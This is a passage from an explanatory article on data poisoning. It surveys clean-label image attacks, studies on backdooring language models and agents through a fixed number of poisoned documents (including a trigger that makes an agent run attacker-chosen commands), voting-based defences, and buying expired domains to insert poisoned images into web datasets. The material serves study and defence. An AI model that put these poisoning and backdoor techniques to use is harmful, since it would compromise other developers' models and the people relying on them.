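Ali Shafahi and colleagues exploited this in *Poison Frogs*. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to read one particular photograph of a stop sign, $t$, as "speed limit 45". The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a speed-limit sign, $b$, and searches for an altered version of it, $p$:

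$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(t)\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of picture $x$. The term $\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(t)\rVert^2$ measures how far those features are from the stop sign's, so making it small makes the picture resemble the stop sign to the last layer. The term $\beta\lVert x - b\rVert^2$ measures how far the pixels have moved from the original photograph, and keeping it small keeps the picture looking like a speed-limit sign to a person. A large $\beta$ leaves the speed-limit sign nearly perfect but does little harm, while a small $\beta$ brings the features closer to the stop sign's but visibly damages the picture. The attacker's program starts from $b$, then repeatedly takes a small step that brings the features closer to the stop sign's and pulls the pixels part of the way back towards $b$.

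A reviewer correctly labels the poisoned picture "speed limit 45". The network would initially classify it as a stop sign, so training moves the boundary until the picture falls on the speed-limit side. The photograph $t$ has almost the same features, so it tends to cross the boundary too. It isn't in the training set, so training doesn't use a label for it that would counter this shift.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on a network that had already learned its features. They retrained only the last layer to tell dogs from fish, using 1,800 pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. A single poisoned picture was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target picture, and accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2% on average.

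They warn against expecting a 100% success rate elsewhere. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training pictures, so it could fit every label, including the poisoned picture's. The attacker also knew the frozen layers exactly, which is plausible when a developer builds on a well-known public network. The attacker did not need to know the rest of the training data.

The attack becomes much harder when the developer retrains all the layers. In a test on CIFAR-10, a single poisoned frog picture failed to make the network classify an airplane as a frog, because the earlier layers changed until the poisoned picture had the features of a frog again. To prevent this, the researchers overlaid a faint copy of the target picture, at 30% opacity, on each of 50 poisoned pictures. About 60% of attempts to make the network classify a bird as a dog then succeeded. The retraining was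 still fine-tuning, since the network started from trained parameters.

*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addresses a related weakness: pictures whose features collide in one network may not collide in another. Its convex polytope attack uses several poisoned pictures whose features surround the target's. If a flat boundary puts all of them on the speed-limit side, the target must be on that side too, because its features lie between theirs. The attacker therefore doesn't need any single picture to match the target closely.

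### Gradient matching

A developer who trains a network from scratch starts with random parameters, so the attacker has no settled features to target. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) targets the training steps instead.

The direction of each step comes from the gradient of the loss, which records how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. An attacker who could add the stop-sign photograph $t$ with the false label $y^*$, "speed limit 45", would get steps that teach the network this mistake. A reviewer might catch that picture. Geiping and colleagues therefore alter real speed-limit signs, for which $y^*$ is the correct label, until they produce steps in nearly the same direction. With $b_j$ for the original speed-limit pictures and $\delta_j$ for the changes to their pixels, the two gradients are

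$$g_t = \nabla_\theta J\big(f_\theta(t),\, y^*\big), \qquad g_p = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta J\big(f_\theta(b_j + \delta_j),\, y^*\big)$$

and the attacker chooses the changes to minimise

$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

This quantity is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A limit on how much any pixel may change serves the same purpose as the $\beta$ term in feature collision. If the gradients match closely, a training step that improves the network's answers on the altered speed-limit signs also makes it more likely to classify the stop sign as "speed limit 45".

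Ideally the match would hold at every stage of training, but the attacker can't know the parameters the developer's network will pass through. Geiping and colleagues calculate the changes on one trained network of their own and rely on them to work on the developer's network too. The attack succeeded 90% of the time against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, using 500 poisoned pictures (1% of the training set) and pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. They tried ten targets, each on eight newly trained networks. Success fell to 1.25% when they replaced gradient matching with the feature-collision objective in the same set-up.

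Developers usually crop and flip training pictures at random to give the network more variety to learn from, a practice called data augmentation. In one comparison, augmentation cut the success rate of an early version of the attack from 100% to 32.5%. The rate recovered to 91.25% when the attacker also applied random crops and flips while calculating the changes to the images.

The attack also worked on ImageNet, which has over a million training pictures. With 0.05% of them poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8, it succeeded against 80% of networks trained from scratch. This is the best evidence that clean-label poisoning works beyond small pictures and datasets.

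### Backdoors without wrong labels

Suppose the attacker sticks the yellow square on 100 of the 900 speed-limit signs from the earlier example and adds no mislabelled stop signs. Every label is now correct, and the honest rule and the square rule both match all 1,800, so learning the square does not lower the loss.

Tsipras and colleagues confirmed that this simple version fails. Even when they put the trigger on 1,250 pictures, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 class, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

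They solved this by making the poisoned pictures harder to recognise. They altered each picture slightly to increase a separate trained network's penalty for the correct label, much as the sticker researchers did with a finished classifier. Then they added the trigger. A network training on these pictures has difficulty learning from their ordinary content, so it relies on the trigger. The researchers checked this by removing the trigger from the poisoned pictures during training, and the network then got them wrong.

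They trained their networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. With 75 poisoned pictures, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the classes. A fainter trigger, tested with data augmentation, needed at least 300 pictures, or 0.6%. The attacker could then use a bolder version of the trigger on the finished network. If the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the bold one worked almost every time.

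Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) tested the idea on traffic signs in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*. They trained LeNet-5, a small, early neural network, on about 16,000 pictures of German signs in 16 classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The trigger was a faint pattern of stripes across the whole picture. They added it to 20% of the pictures in one class, roughly 200 pictures or a little over 1% of the training set, and did nothing else to make those pictures harder to recognise.

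When "speed limit 50" was the poisoned class, the network misread several other striped signs as "speed limit 50", and other speed limits were the easiest to convert. Across four choices of poisoned class, success ranged from 26% to 73% with the weakest stripes reported and from 78% to 93% with the strongest. These averages cover only the seven signs easiest to attack, so the rate for all signs must be lower. Barni and colleagues call the traffic-sign attack effective "to some extent" and say that correct labels require about ten times as many altered pictures as wrong labels. The stripes also covered the background, so an attacker would have to tamper with the camera's picture or find a version that works on the sign alone.

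### Testing the attacks under the same conditions

These success rates come from tests with different networks, datasets and limits on visible damage. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues built a common test in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020; final version 2021). They first reproduced each attack roughly as its inventors had run it, then changed one condition at a time. Each figure below comes from about 100 trials on CIFAR-10.

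| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Standard training method, with data augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% |
| Developer uses ResNet-18, a common network | 4% | same as original | 80% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% |
| Network learned its features from a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% |

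Most changes weakened the attack, and some nearly eliminated it. The limit on pixel changes matters because some supposedly clean pictures were visibly altered. Schwarzschild and colleagues show a picture of a cat that feature collision had smeared beyond recognition, so a reviewer would be unlikely to label it "cat".

The table doesn't justify dismissing all of these attacks, though. The convex polytope attack's success rate rose to 100% when the network had learned its features from other data, which is how developers normally reuse networks. The backdoor's 1% is also somewhat unfair, because the test put the trigger in one corner of the picture. Tsipras and colleagues had already found that random cropping and flipping defeat a one-corner trigger, and that copying the trigger into all four corners solves the problem.

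Schwarzschild and colleagues attribute part of the fall in the second row to the training method, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which the inventors of feature collision had not used. Their results for feature collision suggest otherwise, because with augmentation, switching from the original training method to this one raised the attack's success rate from 42% to 51%. The switch did lower the convex polytope attack's success rate, from 37% to 12%, although the paper's main text gives the last figure as 19%.

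They then tested every attack under the same rules, with pixel changes of at most 8, randomly chosen targets and ordinary training. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned pictures, feature collision succeeded 1.3% of the time, the convex polytope attack 0.7%, the label-consistent backdoor 1% and gradient matching 26%. In the fine-tuning test, with 25 poisoned pictures among 2,500, a refinement of the polytope attack called bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the developer's network and 8.5% when the attacker did not.

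The benchmark is good evidence that an attack's reported success rate is a poor guide to how well it works against a developer who trains differently. Gradient matching is still a serious attack on networks trained from scratch, even at a 26% success rate, because an attacker with a single target may only need to succeed once. The researchers also found that results change with dataset size even when the poisoning rate stays the same, so a percentage from CIFAR-10 doesn't transfer directly to a larger dataset.

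### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes, targeting each of the nine other classes for each picture. They poisoned 1% of the training set and trained eight networks from scratch per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, compared with the benchmark's 26%, but their attacker knew the network's design and how the developer would train it. The benchmark's figure is an average over three designs, and its attacker knew only one of them.

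Few of the 900 attacks were close to that average. About 59% worked on all eight networks, and about 17% worked less than 40% of the time. To find out which pictures are vulnerable, the researchers trained 100 networks on unpoisoned data and recorded how often the networks classified each picture correctly during training. Attacks on pictures that the networks often got wrong succeeded 93.83% of the time on average. For the pictures they got right most reliably, the rate dropped as low as 47.28% for some of the wrong classes.

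If road signs behave the same way, a clean stop sign in good light is harder to poison than a faded one behind a branch, which a car might misread anyway. That makes the average less worrying, but 47% is still high for one of the hardest pictures to attack.

A developer who has already caught a few poisoned pictures can use them to find most of the others. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) needs a small set of pictures that an expert has confirmed as either clean or poisoned. It compares the features of every other training picture with this set and removes those that most resemble the confirmed poisons. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures from feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching, and cut attack success to 5% or less while discarding under 2% of the data. The poisoned pictures therefore have something in common, even though professional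 annotators miss most of them. This weakens an older claim by Geiping and colleagues, who reported that filters for unusual pictures did little better than guessing because their poisoned pictures were spread among the clean ones.

### How much an outsider would have to know

Attackers achieved most of the high success rates when they knew the developer's network. Geiping and colleagues' poisoned pictures, made with ResNet-18 under the benchmark's rules, worked on 45% of ResNet-18 networks but only 8% of VGG11 networks, which have a different design. Using six networks of three designs to make the pictures raised the VGG11 figure to 35%, but two of the six were VGG11 networks, so the attacker had still guessed the right design.

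They also tried a system they could not inspect, Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a classifier on pictures a customer uploads. They uploaded ImageNet with 0.1% of the pictures poisoned and allowed pixel changes of up to 32, four times the benchmark's limit. In five runs with one target, the system ranked the wrong class among its top five answers every time, but ranked it first only once. That one success shows that the attack is possible without inside knowledge, but five runs are too few to estimate how often it would work.

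The need to know the dataset may be less of an obstacle. Gradient matching requires a trained network and the pictures that the attacker will poison, but not the rest of the training set. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label backdoor for an attacker who has only representative pictures of one class, and reports that poisoning 0.05% of the training set is enough. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives its trigger, a fine checkerboard pattern, from a formula, so the attacker doesn't have to train a stand-in network. It reports better results than earlier clean-label attacks with similarly small pixel changes. However, *FFCBA* (2025), which proposes a backdoor of its own, describes the success of earlier clean-label backdoors as unstable across datasets and networks.

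Targeted attacks on a stop sign have a more basic difficulty. Feature collision and gradient matching, as tested here, aim at one exact photograph, but a car takes its own. Schwarzschild and colleagues couldn't rephotograph the objects in CIFAR-10, so they flipped the target pictures left to right. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and the convex polytope attack's fell from 88% to 40%. Flipping may be a bigger change than a slightly different camera angle, but none of the pictures an approaching car takes will match the attacker's exactly. A backdoor avoids this difficulty because its trigger is meant to work on new pictures.

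## How many poisoned examples are enough

Researchers usually give the size of a poisoning attack as a share of the training data, such as the 1% of CIFAR-10 or 0.05% of ImageNet in the clean-label experiments. But the same share can mean very different numbers of pictures for an attacker to make. CLIP, an OpenAI model, was trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, according to *CleanCLIP* (2023), a study of how to protect such models. The table compares CLIP's training set with a small dataset of 10,000 pictures.

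| What the attacker controls | In 10,000 pictures | In 400 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the data | 100 pictures | 4,000,000 pictures |
| 0.01% of the data | 1 picture | 40,000 pictures |
| 250 pictures | 2.5% | about 0.00006% |

An attack that has to poison a fixed share of the training data needs 40,000 times as many pictures for CLIP as for the small dataset. But if a fixed number of pictures is enough, a bigger dataset is no harder to poison, and may even be easier because it draws on more sources that an attacker could tamper with.

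Judging from the training loss, the number of poisoned examples needed probably depends on the kind of attack. If the mislabelled stop signs look just like the correctly labelled ones, the outcome depends on the share that are mislabelled. But if all the mislabelled signs bear a yellow square, no correctly labelled picture conflicts with them, even if a million more are added. The extra pictures might still make the network forget the square between one poisoned picture and the next, and only experiments can show how strong that effect is.

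### Three pictures in three million

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis attacked models like CLIP. In these models, one network turns a picture $a$ into a list of numbers $f(a)$, and another turns a caption $b$ into a list $g(b)$ of the same length. Training raises the similarity $f(a)\cdot g(b)$ for matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the picture.

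The captions come from the internet along with the pictures, not from human labelers, so nobody has to approve a false caption and the attacker doesn't need the elaborate methods of clean-label poisoning. Carlini and Terzis paired one chosen photograph with several different captions that mentioned the wrong class. They varied the captions because the training program can fit a single false pair by changing how it represents either the picture or the caption. With several captions, it is easier to change how it represents the one picture.

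Researchers trained 32 models on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million image-caption pairs. With three of the pairs poisoned, the models put a target photograph in the attacker's chosen class, out of 1,000 possible classes, 40% of the time. The researchers also tried a backdoor triggered by a small checkerboard patch in the upper left corner of a picture. It succeeded 50% of the time when they poisoned 300 pictures, or 0.01% of the data. None of the poisoned models did significantly worse on ordinary pictures.

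These numbers are far smaller than the 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 tests. But the three-picture attack puts the target photograph itself into the training set, so, like the targeted clean-label attacks, it aims at one specific picture.

Carlini and Terzis repeated the targeted attack on a dataset of 15 million pictures, where 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. They conclude that the larger dataset isn't much harder to poison, but the attack used five times as many poisoned pairs as on the smaller one and succeeded half as often. If only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, 15 should have worked at least as well as three. The datasets also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it gives no support to the idea that a fixed number is enough for a dataset of any size.

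Even 15 million pairs is far fewer than the 400 million in the full CLIP dataset. *CleanCLIP* also used 3 million pairs, because of limits on storage and computing power. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), a later defence, assumes the same kind of attacker, who can add pairs but can't touch the training program. For the full CLIP dataset, the backdoor might take 300 poisoned pictures if the number matters or 40,000 if the share does. Whether an outsider could add 40,000 depends on how people assemble such datasets.

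### The 250-document study

The best evidence comes from research on text models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied model size and dataset size together in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, collaborated on the study with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute.

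A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Its first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, uses huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

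The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the model was meant to respond to it with gibberish, a harmless behaviour. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. According to Anthropic's own account of the study, researchers can measure gibberish as soon as pretraining ends. Other behaviours, such as writing insecure code, are hard to measure reliably until the model has had further training.

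To measure gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, where the model gives the $t$-th token a probability of $p_t$, it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big)$$

A model with a perplexity of 50 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted an average rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

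The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so a 22-fold difference in share did not change whether the attack worked.

"Near-constant" is still a slightly loose description. The researchers tested only three quantities of poisoned documents, so the final results are consistent with one model size needing 110 documents and another needing 240. Anthropic's charts of the training runs show that the two largest models began to produce gibberish after reading roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the smallest after roughly 150 to 250. If there is a trend, larger models need slightly fewer.

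Smaller experiments had the same result. The researchers took Pythia, an openly available model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% and found that the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had read. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. The researchers suspect the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the behavior.

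They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much shorter stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In these tests the behaviour was harmful, since Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo learned the switch to German from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. For $m$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $N$, the researchers fitted this curve to the results:

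$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{N}\right)^{0.9^{m}}$$

According to the curve, an 80% success rate requires only about a sixth more poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 examples than in one of 1,000. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data, so the curve is unreliable for datasets far outside this range.

The required number also varies with the developer's settings. When the researchers varied the size of the training steps on GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90. The number is therefore constant only for a given behaviour and way of training.

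Anthropic adds that getting any chosen text into the training data is harder for an attacker than reaching the required number of poisoned examples. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

### Other behaviours need other numbers

Souly and colleagues did not test models larger than 13 billion parameters or harmful behaviours planted during pretraining. They also did not test whether planted behaviours survive the full training that a commercial model receives. The switch to German faded slowly when they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, but it almost disappeared when they trained the model to answer German questions in English. This training was a stand-in for safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples of this kind cut the attack's success rate to below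 30%. But the stand-in targets the unwanted behaviour directly, which a developer has no reason to do for a behaviour nobody has thought of.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour and a fuller course of training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them in three further stages on clean data to make agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. In the 4-billion-parameter model, with 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the backdoor worked on 10.5% of test prompts on average over three runs when the trigger was a string of rare characters, and on 92.7% when the trigger was one that can occur naturally in a user's request.

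So a backdoor planted in pretraining can survive a long course of clean training, but the number of documents is nothing like 250. By Hu and colleagues' figures, 0.1% comes to about 500,000 documents. They tried smaller amounts with the rare-character trigger, in one run each:

| Share poisoned | Approximate number of documents | Prompts on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 20.0% |
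| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% |

Ten times as many documents as in the gibberish study produced a backdoor that hardly ever worked. Even the 1.4% success rate overstates how often a single attempt worked, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them contained the command. They attribute the odd order of the last two rows to chance. The experiment shows that 250 documents are not always enough to poison a language model. It doesn't contradict the finding that dataset size matters little, since all the models were trained on the same amount of text.

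*SilentCall* (2026) comes closer to a replication. It studies backdoors in how an agent uses software tools, and reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even where 750 would have been nearly half of the data, and successes became common from about 1,000. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. The number needed was also at least eight times the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German.

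The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) describes fine-tuning tests in which the backdoor should activate only when a text contains all of $k$ chosen strings, for $k$ from 1 to 10. With nine strings, some runs had not learned the rule after 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most had not. An attacker who wants a complex trigger, perhaps to avoid setting it off by accident, has to supply far more poisoned examples.

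These results suggest that a few hundred poisoned pictures of road signs could be enough for a simple trigger such as a yellow square, even in a very large dataset. This extrapolates from text to pictures, and the only direct comparison of two picture datasets, by Carlini and Terzis, is slight evidence against it.

### A vote among separately trained models

A successful experiment proves that some number of poisoned examples is enough for one attack on one system, but a failed experiment doesn't prove that the same number would be too few for every attack. Souly and colleagues' attacks failed with 100 documents, but better documents might succeed. To rule out every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, a developer needs a mathematical proof. Such a proof is hard to produce for ordinary training because a single example can in principle influence every parameter.

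Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, got around this by limiting each example's influence. Their method divides the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new picture. A fixed rule assigns each training picture to a part according to its own content (in the experiments, the sum of its pixel values), so adding one picture cannot move the others to different parts. A poisoned picture can therefore corrupt at most one model, whatever its content or label.

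Suppose 101 models vote on a photograph of a stop sign, and 70 answer "stop" while 31 answer "speed limit". In the worst case, each poisoned picture the attacker adds lands in a different model's part of the training data and changes that model's vote from "stop" to "speed limit", which narrows the lead by two.

| Poisoned pictures added | "Stop" votes, at worst | "Speed limit" votes, at worst | Result |
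|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 31 | stop |
| 19 | 51 | 50 | stop |
| 20 | 50 | 51 | speed limit |

With $v_1$ votes for the winner and $v_2$ for the runner-up, the number of added pictures that the result is certain to survive is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here that gives 39/2, rounded down to 19. (If the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller, which makes no difference in this example.) The guarantee ends at 20, but an attack with 20 pictures will not necessarily work. Every one of the 20 would have to reach a different model that had voted "stop" and completely change its answer, and a real attack would probably need many more.

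The figure of 19 applies to pictures the attacker adds. Altering a picture already in the dataset counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered version may end up in a different part and affect a second model. The guarantee in this example therefore covers only nine altered pictures.

The developer can use the formula without a clean dataset, which nobody can be sure of having, because the argument applies to removing pictures as well as adding them. If the models trained on the possibly poisoned data vote 70 to 31, then removing up to 19 added pictures would not have changed the answer.

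Levine and Feizi tested the method on German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. The last column below gives the number of additions or removals for which at least half of the test pictures are both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
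| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |

The accuracy column shows how much accuracy is lost in getting the guarantee. With 50 models, each one learns 43 classes of traffic sign from fewer than 800 pictures, or about 18 per class, and voting makes up for only part of the loss. The single classifier in the stop-sign sticker experiments reached 95.7% on a slightly different version of the same dataset. A drop from about 96% to 89% would be hard to accept in a car, because it means more than twice as many misread signs on an ordinary day in exchange for protection against an attack that may never come. Adding more models doesn't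 help. With 100, each model is so inaccurate that the votes split among too many classes, and the guarantee shrinks as well.

Much less accuracy is lost if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn visual features from all the pictures without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the data for the final step. With 400 models, this version is 95.80% accurate on the traffic signs and guarantees the result against 176 changed labels. It gives no guarantee against clean-label poisoning.

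On CIFAR-10, the proof covers nine added pictures or four altered ones, while most of the clean-label attacks altered 500. Those attacks targeted ordinary single networks, so they don't show that altering 500 pictures would defeat the voting system. The system might well be safe against numbers in between, but the proof doesn't cover them.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data. The formula holds for any picture, including one of a stop sign with a yellow square on it. If 70 of 101 models still read that sign as "stop", 19 added pictures cannot have changed the answer. The guarantee does not cover evasion attacks such as the stop-sign stickers.

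Later methods keep the vote but change how they divide the data. Bagging draws a random sample for each model, so its guarantees hold with a stated probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets the models' training sets overlap in a planned way. There may not be much more to gain from such changes. If a model needs $n$ examples to perform well, a dataset of $N$ examples is enough for only $N/n$ separately trained models. Each added picture can narrow the lead by two votes, so the guarantee can cover at most $N/(2n)$ added pictures. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit for all defences. If the conjecture is true, this kind of vote is already within a constant factor of the best achievable defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible.

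By the same arithmetic, the guarantee can grow with the dataset. Ten times as many traffic-sign pictures could supply ten times as many models of the same quality and raise the guaranteed number from 20 to around 200. But Souly and colleagues found that 20 times more clean text gave no protection in ordinary training. The vote is still a poor fit for large models, because developers train them on enormous datasets to get abilities that a model trained on a small part of the data would lack.

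## How images get into public datasets

If a backdoor in a model like CLIP requires poisoning 0.01% of the training data, the attacker has to get 40,000 pictures into a collection of 400 million. In most poisoning experiments, researchers skip this step by editing their own copy of a dataset and training on it. Whether an outsider could poison somebody else's dataset depends on who collects the pictures, who labels them and how the pictures reach the developer.

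### Files, uploads and lists of links

Older image datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and the German traffic-sign benchmark, are distributed as files. A research group gathers pictures, has people label them, and puts the pictures and labels on a server. Every developer downloads the same pictures, so to poison the dataset an outsider has to get a picture in before the labelling or break into the server.

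Crowdsourced collections take material from the public. Members of Mapillary, a platform for street-level photographs, upload their own pictures, and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. Contributing is easy, but other people decide which contributions go into a training set.

The largest public image datasets are lists of web addresses where pictures can be found, rather than collections of the pictures. LAION-5B, from the non-profit research organisation LAION, lists more than five billion addresses, each with a caption. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) explains that LAION took the addresses and captions from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The captions are "alt text", the description that a website's author attaches to a picture. LAION then used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its caption and dropped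 the poor matches. Developers who train on LAION-5B download the pictures from the original websites. *DataComp* (2023) describes CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion address-caption pairs that works the same way.

Publishing links to pictures avoids the need to store several hundred terabytes of images and the copyright and privacy problems of copying them. It also means nobody looks at most of the pictures.

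An outsider could put a picture of a marked stop sign online with the alt text "speed limit sign" and wait for the next crawl. This attacker controls both the picture and the caption, but has to guess which websites the collectors will use. A filter like LAION's would probably also drop many pairs whose captions don't match their pictures. Posting on a popular site would improve the odds of being collected, since nearly 155 million of LAION-5B's pairs, or about one in forty, come from Pinterest, according to Knowing Machines' *models all the way*.

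### Pictures that change after the list is published

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to poison a dataset without this guesswork. In one method, someone who controls a website changes the pictures on it after the dataset's list of image addresses is published. The list stays the same, but a developer who uses it sees different pictures from the ones its makers saw, so they called the method split-view poisoning.

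A stranger can easily gain control of a website. Its owner only leases the domain name, the part of the address that identifies the site. If the owner stops paying, anyone can lease the name and decide what appears at every address under it, including any listed in a published dataset.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over by buying expired domains. Three were older collections of celebrities' faces, and seven paired web pictures with captions. In May and again in August 2022, the researchers used two data centres to look up every domain, and they counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They also checked that each expired domain was for sale from a domain seller, and left out names that speculators already held.

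At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, an earlier LAION list, that is about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.02% to 0.79%, depending on the dataset, according to the paper's text. The paper's table has slightly lower figures, some of which are shown in the table below.

| Dataset | Pictures | Released | Share on expired domains | Share available for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
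|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 60,000 | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 100,000 | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
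| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to expire, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M came out during the study, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

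Taking over a domain affects only people who download the pictures afterwards. To find out whether anyone still did, Carlini and colleagues leased six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, starting in August 2022. They received about 15 million requests a month. To screen out web crawlers and other unrelated traffic, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on their domains and those pictures made up at least half of its requests there. Their server returned error messages instead of pictures, but they report that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads over six months.

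This is strong evidence that an outsider with very little money could have put images into other people's training data in 2022 and 2023. The effect on finished models is less clear, because nobody knows how many of those downloads were used to train a model that people used.

### The attacker can't change the caption

An attacker who takes over a domain controls the images on it but not their captions, which are stored in the published list. Carlini and Terzis had assumed that the attacker could also write the captions, so the new study tested whether poisoning still works when the attacker controls only the images.

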